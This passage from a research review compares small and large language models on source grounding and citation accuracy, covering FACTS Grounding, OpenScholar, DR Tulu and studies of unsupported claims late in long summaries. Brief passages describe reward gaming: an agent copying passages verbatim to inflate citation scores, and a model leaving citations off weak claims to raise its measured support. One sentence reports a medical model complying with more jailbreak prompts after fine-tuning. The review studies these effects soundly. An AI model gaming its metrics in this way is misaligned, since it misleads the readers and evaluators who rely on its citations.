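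| Model | Parameters | FACTS Grounding (%) | SimpleQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 43.8 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 62.0 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 27B | 62.4 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B | 36.4 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 70.1 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 75.8 | 6.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 74.9 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | undisclosed | 84.6 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | undisclosed | 82.8 | 44.3 |

Going from 1 to 4 billion parameters added 34 points to Gemma 3's score, and going from 4 to 12 billion added 6. The 27B model scored about a point lower than the 12B, which is within the margin of error. Gemma 2 gained almost nothing between 9 and 27 billion. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored almost 10 points higher under what appear to be the same judges, so the judges' mistakes can't explain why the larger Gemma models stopped improving.

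SimpleQA scores kept rising with size. A larger model stores more facts, but that helps little when the answer has to come from a document. Model generation mattered more for grounding than size did, since the 4B Gemma 3 scored almost 8 points higher than the 27B Gemma 2. The 4B Gemma 3 also came within a point of GPT-4o mini, which scored 71.0% in the original tests, and the 12B Gemma 3 was 3 points behind GPT-4o's 78.8%.

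The large jump from 1B to 4B isn't purely an effect of size, because Google DeepMind trained the 1B model on 2 trillion tokens, the 4B on 4 trillion and the 12B on 12 trillion. The scores also combine unsupported claims with failures to meet the request, and a very small model probably fails to meet the request more often.

The levelling off may also be specific to Gemma, since the larger and newer Llama 3.3 70B clearly beat Llama 3.1 8B on the FACTS examples in PIC-Bench.

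Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) doesn't include FACTS Grounding. Its closest result is on RULER, which tests whether a model can find and use information in long inputs. At 32,000 tokens, the length of the longest FACTS documents, accuracy was 83.0% for the model with 2.3 billion effective parameters, 95.2% for the 4.5B, 96.4% for the 12B and 96.8% for the 31B. Most of the gain again came between the smallest models, but at 128,000 tokens the 31B model still led the 12B by 5 points. Finding the right information is also only part of grounding, because a model can find it and then add something the input doesn't support.

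These results don't show how much training for grounding can achieve. The Gemma models are general instruction-tuned models, but they aren't a clean baseline, because Google DeepMind included some examples in Gemma 3's training that encourage attribution to the supplied text, hedging and refusals. Google DeepMind reports that such data improved "factuality metrics", but gives no scores with and without it. The Gemma 4 report repeats the statement, also without figures. The scores are most useful as a target. A model of about 8 billion parameters trained for grounding should beat 70% to 76% on the full benchmark with the original judges, since general models of 4 and 12 billion parameters already reach that range.

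### MediPhi: trained for medicine

MediPhi is a collection of seven medical models that Microsoft researchers built from Phi-3.5-mini, a general model with 3.8 billion parameters. Five specialize in areas such as clinical text, medical guidelines and medical coding. The sixth merges those five, and the seventh, MediPhi-Instruct, is the merged model after further training on clinical tasks. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) describes this training, which was for clinical work in general and didn't target grounding.

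In *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models*, Corbeil, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the collection on 219 medical examples from FACTS Grounding, all under 5,000 tokens. A single judge, apparently GPT-4o, labelled each sentence of an answer as supported, unsupported, contradictory or needing no support. The specialists and the merged model did about as well as Phi-3.5-mini. MediPhi-Instruct raised the share of supported sentences by "more than 10%", but Corbeil and colleagues don't say whether this is a relative gain or percentage points.

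Some of this improvement may have nothing to do with grounding, because MediPhi-Instruct also wrote a smaller share of sentences that needed no support, such as disclaimers and greetings. If an answer has seven supported sentences, one unsupported sentence and two disclaimers, 70% of its sentences are supported. Removing the disclaimers raises that share to 88%, even though the unsupported claim remains. But cutting disclaimers alone would also raise the unsupported share, here from 10% to 13%, and MediPhi-Instruct's fell. At least part of the gain is therefore real, unless the model wrote more supported sentences with the same number of errors.

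Corbeil and colleagues credit the gain to the model's broad clinical training. Better medical knowledge probably doesn't explain it, because the specialist models didn't improve and the further training raised the average on four multiple-choice medical tests only from 63.4% to 64.5%. Practice in working from a supplied clinical text is a more likely cause, but the experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include a version of Phi-3.5-mini with the same amount of general instruction training.

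ClimateGPT's training had the opposite effect, so specialising a model in a subject can evidently help or harm grounding, depending on the training examples. MediPhi-Instruct's training also made it comply with 12.1% more of the harmful requests than Phi-3.5-mini did on one set of prompts designed to get around safety training.

### Ninety per cent or zero

Suppose a patient gives a model a hospital leaflet on knee surgery and asks what to expect. The model writes ten sentences. Nine restate the leaflet's advice on pain relief, exercises and wound care. The tenth adds that most people can drive again after six weeks, but the leaflet doesn't mention driving.

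With sentence scoring, as in the MediPhi study, this answer gets 9/10. In FACTS Grounding it gets zero, because one of its claims is unsupported. If the model made one such addition in each of 100 answers like this, it would score 90% by sentence and 0% by whole answer.

Neither score can be calculated from the other, because the relationship depends on how the errors are spread across answers. Another model might write 90 flawless ten-sentence answers and 10 in which every sentence was made up. Its sentence score and whole-answer score would both be 90%. A sentence score of 90% is therefore compatible with any whole-answer score from 0% to 90%.

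The choice of judge matters almost as much. On the public FACTS examples, GPT-4o accepted 60.8% of GPT-4o mini's answers, while Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 79.4% of the same answers. Averaging several judges' scores reduces the effect of any one judge's strictness.

Smaller samples add more uncertainty. For a whole-answer score near 75%, the margin of error is about 2 points with all 1,719 examples, 6 with 219 and 7 with 150. The examples in a subset may also be easier or harder than the rest. The MediPhi subset covers one field and excludes the longest documents.

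PIC-Bench's 150 FACTS examples give the model a list of claims instead of a document. PIC-LM's precision of about 90% on them is an average over claims, and it doesn't mean that PIC-LM would beat Gemma 3 12B, which scored 75.8% on the full benchmark. The perfect rate also differs greatly from the original benchmark's score. GPT-4o had a perfect rate of 51.3% on the PIC-Bench examples but scored 78.8% on the original benchmark. The difference probably comes mainly from stricter checking, since shorter input should make the task easier.

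Researchers could make such results much easier to compare with little extra work. Jacovi and colleagues published their judge prompts along with the 860 public examples. The MediPhi researchers could have calculated a whole-answer score from their sentence labels by counting the answers with no unsupported or contradictory sentences.

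## Scientific questions: 3B and 8B models against larger systems

FACTS Grounding gives the model the one document it needs. A question about scientific research may need evidence from a dozen papers, which the system first has to find. Readers can check the answer only if it cites a source for each claim. OpenScholar-8B, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, is a small model trained for this work. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) reported in *OpenScholar* that it beat GPT-4o on correctness and that experts preferred its answers to ones written by other experts about half the time.

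### Invented and unsupportive references

A citation can fail because the cited paper doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the sentence. An expert-written answer in OpenScholar's test set, about cooling levitated nanoparticles, cites a real paper on a method called coherent scattering. If the answer had cited that paper for a temperature the paper doesn't report, the citation would have failed in the second way.

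Asai and colleagues asked models without a search tool to answer questions and list the papers they cited. GPT-4o invented 78.7% of its cited papers in computer science and 94.8% in biomedicine, while Llama 3.1 8B invented 92.1% and 97.6%. OpenScholar-8B invented none because of the system's design, not fine-tuning. It cites numbered passages from its prompt, and each number belongs to a real paper, so almost any model would avoid invented references in the same setup.

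Supporting each sentence is harder. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations support, counting only statements that need a citation. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement and aren't redundant, and citation F1 combines the two. Recall is closer to grounding than precision is, but it also counts a well-supported statement as a failure if the citation is missing.

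This difference can be large. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors in AI-Q, an Nvidia system in which several models search, take notes and write a report. The model in charge of the final report introduced 84.7% of the errors in it. Only about 31% of these were claims its input didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. So a citation recall of 50% doesn't mean a model made up half its claims.

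### How OpenScholar writes an answer

OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers, split into about 234 million passages. A retriever picks the 100 passages closest in meaning to the question, and searches of Semantic Scholar and academic websites add others. Another small model, the reranker, processes each passage together with the question and scores its relevance. For questions that need several papers, the language model receives the ten best passages, with at most three from any one paper.

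The model drafts an answer with numbered citations and then writes up to three comments on its draft, which might point out, for example, that the answer covers only one type of task. If material is missing, the model also writes a new search query, and the system adds the passages it finds before the next revision. Finally, the model checks whether the passages support each statement that needs a citation, and inserts citations where they are missing. If the model wrote a claim from memory, even the closest passage may not quite support it, and citing that passage will make the answer look better grounded than it is.

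To create training data, Asai and colleagues ran the whole process with Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote questions based on the abstracts of 10,000 papers and answered them. The model then compared the first draft of each answer with the final version, and chose the draft about 20% of the time because the revisions had over-edited the text or made it repetitive. It also graded the version it chose, and Asai and colleagues kept only answers that scored at least 4.5 out of 5 for both organisation and factual and citation accuracy.

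The 8B model is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned to write answers, comments and revisions. Half of its 130,000 training examples came from scientific fields and half from general ones. A model that grades its own answers may miss its own mistakes, so this filter is probably weaker than PIC-LM's, which compared every answer with a list of claims.

### GPT-4o with and without the papers

In the table, correctness is a score on 100 computer science questions. Experts listed the points that a good answer should include, and covering them makes up 60% of the score. The other 40% covers general qualities such as length, expertise and citations. The last column averages citation F1 over four sets of questions that require several papers to answer.

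| System | Correctness | Mean citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, passages only | 46.7 | 31.6 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 51.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, passages only | 48.5 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, full process | 52.5 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4o, no search | 45.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o, passages only | 52.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4o, full process | 57.7 | 43.0 |
| PaperQA2 (built on GPT-4o) | 45.6 | 52.0 |

In the abstract of the 2024 preprint, OpenScholar-8B scores 5% higher than GPT-4o and 7% higher than PaperQA2, another system for reviewing literature. *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations* (Turner, 2026) reports leads of 6.1% and 5.5% from the journal version, published in *Nature* in February 2026. The journal version's leads match the differences in the preprint's table (51.1 − 45.0 and 51.1 − 45.6), so they are percentage points and probably come from the same experiment.

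GPT-4o had no papers to work from in this comparison. When it received passages from OpenScholar's collection, it scored 52.4, slightly higher than the 8B model, and with the full process it scored 57.7. The small model's lead in correctness therefore came from its search system, which GPT-4o lacked.

The 8B model's citations scored higher than GPT-4o's even when both used the full process, at 49.6 to 43.0 on average. But PaperQA2 and the 70B Llama, which had no special training, both scored higher than the 8B model. The strongest argument for the 8B model is its price, an estimated $0.003 per computer science question, compared with $0.01 for the 70B model and $0.05 for GPT-4o in the same process.

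### What the fine-tuning added

Asai and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time and repeated the computer science test.

| Version of OpenScholar-8B | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning | 49.4 | 42.3 |
| No reranker | 49.6 | 28.2 |
| No self-feedback | 51.1 | 50.2 |
| No citation check | 49.3 | 44.0 |

On these questions, Llama 3.1 8B had a citation F1 of 26.1 when it only received passages. The full process raised this by 16.2 points without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning added another 5.6. Retrieval and checking contributed about three times as much as training. The reranker mattered most, which makes sense because a model can't cite good evidence it never receives.

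Self-feedback slightly lowered the small model's citation score but raised GPT-4o's from 31.0 to 39.5. The small model had already been trained on revised answers, so its first drafts may have had less to gain from revision. It may also be worse at using its own feedback.

Fine-tuning helped more when the prompt contained more passages. As passages were added, the citation F1 of Llama 3.1 8B fell to as low as 10 without fine-tuning but stayed at around 40 with it. The 70B Llama also stayed at around 40, even without fine-tuning.

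### What experts preferred

Sixteen experts compared the systems' answers to 108 questions with answers written by other experts. They preferred OpenScholar-8B's answer in 50.8% of comparisons and the human answer in 36.9%, and called the rest ties. They preferred GPT-4o's answer in 70.0% of comparisons when it used the full OpenScholar process and in 31.9% when it answered without search.

The experts liked the breadth of the 8B model's answers but found them less well organised than the human ones. The model's answers were also twice as long as the human ones, which may have helped their ratings. Asai and colleagues tested the effect of length only for the GPT-4o version. When they shortened its answers to about the length of the human ones, experts still preferred them or called a tie in 75% of comparisons, down from 77%.

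These preferences are weak evidence about grounding. In a sample of 59 written explanations, 29% gave coverage as a reason for the choice and only 9% mentioned citations.

### A 3B model trained on the same data

Kelber, Jobst and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on OpenScholar's training data. Their system is much simpler than OpenScholar, with no reranker or citation check. A classifier identifies whether the user wants an answer, a summary, a simpler version of a text, or a fact about a paper or author, and then selects a search method. For questions, the system retrieves passages from 165,000 papers.

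They tested it on the 108 questions that the experts had answered. A judge model graded organisation, coverage and relevance from 1 to 5, and the table gives the mean grade.

| Model | Passages supplied | Mean grade | Citation F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 4.19 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 4.32 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 3.72 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 4.04 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | Yes | 3.98 | 23.9 |
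| OpenScholar-8B | Yes | 4.12 | 42.8 |

The fine-tuned row shows the run with five passes through the data. Fine-tuning all of the 3B model's parameters brought it almost level with an ordinary 8B model. It isn't clear whether LoRA worked as well, because the paper's text describes the LoRA models as 3B but a table caption describes them as 8B.

Both models were still far behind OpenScholar-8B. Its reranker and citation check, which the simpler system lacks, are more likely to be the main reasons than the size of its paper collection. Llama 3.1 8B had a citation F1 of 24.9% here and 25.3% when Asai and colleagues gave it passages from a collection more than 200 times as large.

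Supplying passages lowered the mean grade by 0.47 for the 3B model and 0.28 for the 8B. Kelber and colleagues suggest that long prompts with several passages make writing harder for small models. That is plausible, but the grades don't measure whether the sources support an answer, so a fluent answer from memory can score higher than a more cautious one based on sources. In the OpenScholar tests, however, passages raised Llama 3.1 8B's grade on the same questions from 3.79 to 4.22.

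A test with short biomedical questions from PubMedQA gives clearer evidence that irrelevant text does harm. The collection contains mainly physics and computer science papers, so most retrieved passages were of little use.

| Model | Accuracy without passages (%) | Accuracy with poorly matched passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.4 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.8 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 60.6 | 58.0 |

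The ordinary 3B model lost 15 points and the 8B lost 19, so the smaller model wasn't more easily misled. After fine-tuning, the 3B model lost less than 3 points. It had apparently learned to ignore unhelpful passages, but it was somewhat less accurate when it had to rely on memory.

### 8B and 70B models on medical questions

Bakker and Kamps, in *Generating Long-Form Answers to Biomedical Questions*, compared two Llama models, neither specially trained, in the 2025 round of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. For each of 30 questions, both models received the same ten abstracts and the same prompt. The organisers scored the answers using both human and automatic judgments.

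| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant sentences with a supporting citation (%) | 73.8 | 87.6 |
| Citations that support their sentence (%) | 92.4 | 79.0 |
| Citations that contradict their sentence (%) | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Sentences that the answer needed (%) | 60.4 | 71.6 |
| Harmful sentences (%) | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Seconds per answer | 4.8 | 37.8 |

The small model's citations were more often right, but it left more sentences without good support. The larger model probably added citations to sentences that already had a good one, which lowers the share of correct citations without affecting the share of well-supported sentences.

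The limit of 350 tokens per answer may explain some of the small model's missing support. One of its answers, about a brain injury on a scan, breaks off in the middle of the eleventh sentence, before any citation. One unfinished sentence lowers the coverage of an answer that long by about 9 points. The larger model wrote more concisely and finished its answer to the same question.

The 70B model ran in a compressed 4-bit version on two graphics cards and still took almost eight times as long as the 8B model on one. The test had only 30 questions, so the difference in harmful sentences comes from few cases, but for medical answers that difference matters more than speed.

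### Research agents trained by reinforcement

OpenScholar follows a fixed sequence of steps, whereas a research agent chooses its own searches, reads the results and searches again until it is ready to write. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) presents DR Tulu, an 8B agent of this kind, as the continuation of the OpenScholar work.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 16,000 research sessions written by GPT-5. They then trained it with a version of GRPO in which a judge model scores each report against a list of criteria for that question. A fixed list would be easy to exploit, so GPT-4.1 compares the agent's reports during training and writes new criteria. For example, if the agent starts copying passages word for word to raise its citation precision, a new criterion can penalise this. Pham and colleagues dealt with the same behaviour by giving copied sentences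 no credit.

Shao and colleagues used a separate reward for good citations, but it was slow to compute, so they switched it off after the first 650 of 4,000 training steps. The citations got worse, so they switched it back on for the last 650 steps. The other criteria evidently didn't keep citations accurate over such a long run.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, found a more efficient way to produce the criteria. They build a tree of smaller questions with documents that answer them, then write both the research question and its criteria from the tree. To test the criteria, they replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors. With criteria from the tree, the original report scored higher than the altered one in 93.9% of cases, compared with 86.8% for criteria written from the question and a search. Their 8B agent matched an earlier version of DR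 Tulu on average across three tests, using 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning instead of 9,700.

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trained a still smaller agent, with 4B parameters, using reinforcement learning with rewards for citations. This raised its score for overall report quality from 33.8 to 37.5, equal to that of a 30B agent trained only with SFT, but OpenAI's Deep Research scored 46.5. The test graded qualities such as insight and readability, so it doesn't show how well the sources supported the reports.

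### Has the small models' advantage lasted?

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the trained agents have since been tested against stronger systems. The table, from Zhu and colleagues, shows results on ScholarQA-CS2, a newer version of OpenScholar's computer science test. "Content" measures how well the answer covers the required points, and "relevance" measures how much of it addresses the question.

| System | Content | Relevance | Citation precision | Citation recall |
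|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B with search | 42.8 | 92.1 | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| DR Tulu 8B, earlier version | 89.6 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| DeepRubric 8B | 86.4 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 with search | 92.3 | 93.8 | 67.8 | 45.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 83.1 | 98.3 | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 91.5 | 95.6 | 77.4 | 43.1 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA (Claude Sonnet) | 88.1 | 89.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 |

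The overall score is the average of the four columns, which puts DR Tulu at 86.8 and GPT-5 at 74.8. This lead comes entirely from citations, because GPT-5 is slightly ahead on the average of the first two columns. On the other three tests that Shao and colleagues used, GPT-5 with search beat the final version of DR Tulu by 2.5 to 6.7 points.

Part of the citation gap may come from differences in format. DR Tulu cites the exact passage it used, while GPT-5 and OpenAI Deep Research give only a web address, so Shao and colleagues downloaded each page and used its text as the evidence. If a page was incomplete or blocked the download, a correct citation could count as a failure. The small agents had also been trained with a reward for citations, which are what this test measures.

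Ai2 ScholarQA, a fixed process built on a much larger model, had the best citations of all, so large models can evidently cite well in a system designed for it. The small agents cite better than large models with general search tools, and they cost less than any of these systems. Shao and colleagues put the cost per question at about $0.002 for DR Tulu and $1.30 for Ai2 ScholarQA.

The newest competing models in these tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are from 2025. Turner pointed out in May 2026 that nobody had compared OpenScholar with GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. He also reported from his own use that recent frontier models invent far fewer references than GPT-4o did. But fewer invented references would not close the gap in the table, because citation recall also falls when a real paper does not support the sentence or when the citation is missing.

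## Where unsupported claims appear in long outputs

A single score for a whole answer doesn't show where its unsupported claims are or what makes them more likely. To find out, several studies change one condition at a time, such as how much of each source the model is given, how long the answer is or how large a passage it has to cite. Others compare the beginnings of answers with their ends. Almost all of these studies use models without special training for grounding.

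### Showing the model more of each source

Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, ran an untrained Qwen3 4B on a laptop and had it write cited briefs on 63 research questions. Each question was the title and abstract of a 2025 machine-learning paper, and that paper's references, 17.7 on average, counted as the correct sources. The model received these correct sources in half of the runs and the results of a search of 1,062 documents in the other half. Chaganti also varied how many characters of each source the model saw, counting from the start of the document.

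A small judge model compared each cited claim with the source cited for it. All figures except the number of claims are percentages.

| Sources | Characters shown per source | Cited claims supported | Cited claims per brief | Correct papers cited | Sentences without a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct papers | 400 | 36.7 | 14.7 | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| | 800 | 51.3 | 17.2 | 62.7 | 57.9 |
| | 1,200 | 52.4 | 18.1 | 60.5 | 57.8 |
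| | 1,500 | 58.0 | 18.0 | 60.4 | 57.8 |
| Search results | 400 | 44.6 | 19.2 | 40.3 | 51.2 |
| | 800 | 55.4 | 19.9 | 39.2 | 52.9 |
| | 1,200 | 57.2 | 18.6 | 39.4 | 57.6 |
| | 1,500 | 58.1 | 20.7 | 39.6 | 53.8 |

Most of the gain came between 400 and 800 characters. Four hundred characters is about 65 words, enough for a paper's title and the first few sentences of its abstract, while 1,500 characters is about enough for the title and the whole abstract. In the weakest runs, the model had only a fragment of each abstract to work from, so it's not surprising that it added unsupported claims.

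The extra text mainly increased the number of supported claims the model wrote. With the correct papers, supported cited claims per brief rose from about 5 to 10, while unsupported ones fell only from about 9 to 8. With search results, supported claims rose from about 9 to 12 and unsupported ones fell from about 11 to 9.

At 1,500 characters, both kinds of source produced the same share of supported claims. Chaganti concludes that support depends on how much of a source the model is given, not on whether it is the right source. However, a brief can describe an irrelevant paper accurately. The search found only 43% of the correct papers, and the model cited over 90% of those it received, so improving coverage would require better search.

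Chaganti multiplies the share of supported claims by the share of correct papers cited to get a combined score, "trustworthy coverage". With search results, the score rose from 0.179 to 0.222. This increase of about a quarter is statistically significant, though Chaganti calls it nearly flat.

Showing a model more text doesn't always help. In *WebCiteS* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), models summarised five Chinese web search results and did worse with full pages than with short extracts. The extracts were already well chosen, since human annotators found useful information in 87% of them. Full pages added mostly less relevant text, whereas in Chaganti's test the extra characters completed a truncated abstract. The amount of relevant text probably matters more than the number of characters.

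Chaganti's setup also couldn't show what would happen with whole papers. Eighteen sources of 1,500 characters take up roughly 6,700 tokens, and a 2,000-token brief brings the total above the 8,192 tokens the model could process at once.

### A second judge, and the sentences nobody judged

The gain did not depend on the first judge, since it also appeared when Chaganti rescored all 9,226 cited claims with another small checker, HHEM-2.1-Open. Under HHEM, the share of supported claims rose from 41.9% to 64.5% with the correct papers and from 43.8% to 60.7% with search results.

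The two judges agreed on only 74.9% of the claims, though, and chance alone would produce about 50% agreement. The smaller differences also changed. At 1,500 characters, the gap between correct papers and search results grew from 0.1 points to 3.8. At 400 characters, the surprising 8-point lead for search results shrank to 2.

The 58% figure is uncertain because it depends on the threshold for counting a claim as supported, which was a probability of at least 50% from the first judge. With a threshold of 30% the figure would be about 68%, and with 70% it would be about 50%. Chaganti found that support rose with the amount of text at every threshold, but neither judge's verdicts were compared with human labels on these briefs.

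Both judges could also share a bias. A model that sees more text can copy more of it, and Pham and colleagues found that checkers accept copied sentences more readily. Chaganti didn't measure copying or specify whether the first judge saw each whole source or only the excerpt shown to the model. This judge keeps its best match among several stretches of text, so if it saw only the excerpt, a longer excerpt would give even an unchanged claim more chances to pass.

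A larger problem is that the judges ignored sentences without citations, which made up 51% to 64% of the total. If each cited claim is one sentence, only about a quarter of all sentences in the best runs had a supporting citation. Some of the uncited sentences were probably introductions or links between points, but others may have been claims from the model's memory. A model could raise its score by leaving the citations off its weakest claims.

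In a separate test with shorter briefs, Chaganti tried three ways of repairing a finished draft.

| Version | Cited claims supported (%) | Correct papers cited (%) | Trustworthy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired draft | 43.7 | 38.5 | 0.168 |
| Unsupported claims removed | 68.9 | 26.7 | 0.184 |
| Weak claims rewritten | 65.9 | 29.9 | 0.197 |
| Weak claims given new citations | 67.2 | 27.5 | 0.185 |

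All three repairs raised the share of supported claims by more than 20 points, but the repaired briefs cited fewer of the correct papers. Chaganti concludes that no repair beat the unrepaired draft on trustworthy coverage. However, the paper's figures show small gains on that measure for all three, with the largest from rewriting, though it reports no significance test for them.

### The last fifth of a summary

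Unsupported claims may be more common in some parts of an answer than in others. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They requested short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long ones of about 30% of the article's length. The long summaries fell well short of the target. For 7,000-token articles, the requested length was 1,400 to 1,750 words, but each model's average was between 751 and 925.

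Yang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to split each summary into facts. HHEM, the checker that Chaganti used as a second judge, compared each fact with one piece of the article at a time, and the highest score was kept. Yang and colleagues then divided every summary into five equal parts. The table gives the mean scores out of 100 across the eight article lengths.

| Model | Short: first four fifths | Short: last fifth | Long: first four fifths | Long: last fifth |
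|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 77 | 68 | 71 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 71 | 74 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78 | 73 | 78 | 71 |
| Mistral 7B | 81 | 76 | 83 | 82 |

The last fifth scored 5 to 10 points lower than the rest, except in Mistral's long summaries. The score for GPT-4o mini's long summaries fell steadily from 75 in the first fifth to 62 in the last, while Llama's stayed between 73 and 76 for the first four fifths and then dropped to 66. In Llama's long summaries of scientific papers, medical papers and government reports, the last fifth also scored 5 to 8 points lower on average than the first four fifths.

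These averages only partly support Yang and colleagues' description of the effect as more severe in long summaries. The gap widened slightly for Llama and Qwen, narrowed slightly for GPT-4o mini and almost disappeared for Mistral. Length had a clearer effect on the scores for whole summaries by two of the models. GPT-4o mini averaged 75 on short summaries and 69 on long ones, and Llama averaged 76 and 72.

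Checking only the end of a summary would miss most unsupported facts. If the scores are read as probabilities of support, about a quarter of the unsupported facts in the long summaries by GPT-4o mini, Llama and Qwen were in the last fifth, compared with the 20% expected if they were spread evenly.

### Possible causes and remedies

One possible explanation is that summaries naturally end with less important and less reliable material. To test this, Yang and colleagues looked at human-written summaries of news articles. These summaries' scores dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end, while the scores of Llama's summaries of the same articles fell below 60 in the final part.

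Yang and colleagues suspect that a model attends more to its own text and less to the source as the summary grows. In Llama, the final sentence of a summary received nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle sentence. In Mistral, whose long summaries became only slightly less faithful toward the end, all three received similar amounts. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause. Mistral's short summaries also became less faithful at the end, although the paper treats Mistral as an exception at both lengths.

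The checker, HHEM, may be partly responsible. Models tend to end with a general statement about the whole article. HHEM compared each fact with one piece of the article at a time, so it could give such a statement a low score even if the article as a whole supported it. Godbole and Jia found the same weakness in other checkers that read documents in pieces. Short news summaries written by people rarely end with an overview, so they wouldn't show the problem. Having people check a sample of final sentences would help settle this.

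Yang and colleagues also tried four remedies on articles of 7,000 tokens.

| Method | First four fifths | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 74 | 64 |
| Summarise the article in pieces, then merge | 77 | 75 |
| MInference, which skips part of the attention computation | 76 | 69 |
| LongWriter, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for long outputs | 77 | 70 |
| AdaCAD, which favours words that the source makes more likely | 80 | 64 |

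Small differences here may be due to chance, since the unchanged Llama scored 64 in the last fifth here but 67 in the main experiment at the same article length. Only the first remedy clearly removed the drop. It splits the article into pieces of 2,048 tokens, summarises each one and merges the results, so the model never has to write a long summary directly from a long text. This is practical for a small model, though it takes more model calls.

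AdaCAD is the most informative about what causes the late errors. Strengthening the source's influence helped in the first four fifths of the output but not at all in the last fifth. This suggests that the late errors don't come from neglecting the source, because if they did, the change should have helped most at the end.

LongWriter's summaries averaged 3,291 words, about four times the length of the unchanged Llama's, yet they were slightly better supported overall. A summary that long is more than half the length of the article, and much of it may be close paraphrase. A long output is evidently less risky when the source has enough material to fill it.

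### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

Larger models show something similar. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on summaries of what 2 to 10 documents said about a given subtopic. Errors were more likely towards the end of the summaries. But they counted any point that didn't match their list of relevant points as a hallucination. When they examined more than 700 points by hand, most of the errors were off topic, redundant or too general. The later parts of these summaries may therefore have been less relevant without containing more unsupported claims.

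*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic increase in false claims towards the end of model outputs. It compared relative positions within outputs of similar length, but its plotted results cover only outputs of up to 12 claims, and it had too few longer outputs for statistically significant comparisons between its detection methods. It also checked whether claims were true rather than whether a source supported them. The result is a reason not to assume that every answer gets worse as it goes on, but it provides little evidence about 800-word summaries.

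### Longer answers from memory

The best experiments on length test what models write from memory. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o write about 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, without sources. Only the requested length varied between runs, from 100 to 500 words. An automatic checker looked up each fact in Wikipedia and then, if necessary, searched Google. It agreed with human judges on 89% of a sample of 786 facts.

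In the biographies, the share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On the other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains almost nine times as many false facts as a 100-word one. The chance of an answer without a single error would fall with length even at a constant error rate, and it falls faster when the rate rises.

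Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations. One was that errors lead to more errors, in which case a false statement at the beginning should make the rest less accurate. They changed details in the first sentence of each biography, for example moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o continue the text. The remaining sentences were 91.2% correct, compared with 90.8% after the original opening. An error made the next fact slightly more likely to be wrong, but the effect disappeared after that.

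Zhao and colleagues found little evidence for a second possible explanation, that accuracy falls simply because the model has already written more text. They had GPT-4o write a section on a person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on the person's career. Lengthening the first section from about 100 to 400 words only lowered the accuracy of the second from 92.5% to 92.3%.

The remaining explanation is that the model runs out of facts it has learned well. To test this, Zhao and colleagues compared 400-word texts on a single topic with 400-word texts split evenly between two topics. Writing about early life and career was 88.3% accurate when the two topics shared a text and 86.0% when each had its own. For early life and personal life, the figures were 85.4% and 82.5%. Every text was the same length, so the difference must come from how much the model had to write about each topic.

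These results come from one model that had no sources to stay within, so they don't show how length affects grounding. But a model with sources can also run out of material. A list of ten claims can't fill 500 words unless the writer repeats or adds something. Belem and colleagues tested the extreme case by asking for a summary of a subtopic that the documents didn't discuss. The prompt gave the models a standard reply for this situation, but GPT-4o still wrote a summary up to 44% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 79%. The racing models in Santillana's *Pitwall* similarly invented drivers when they had data on only one car.

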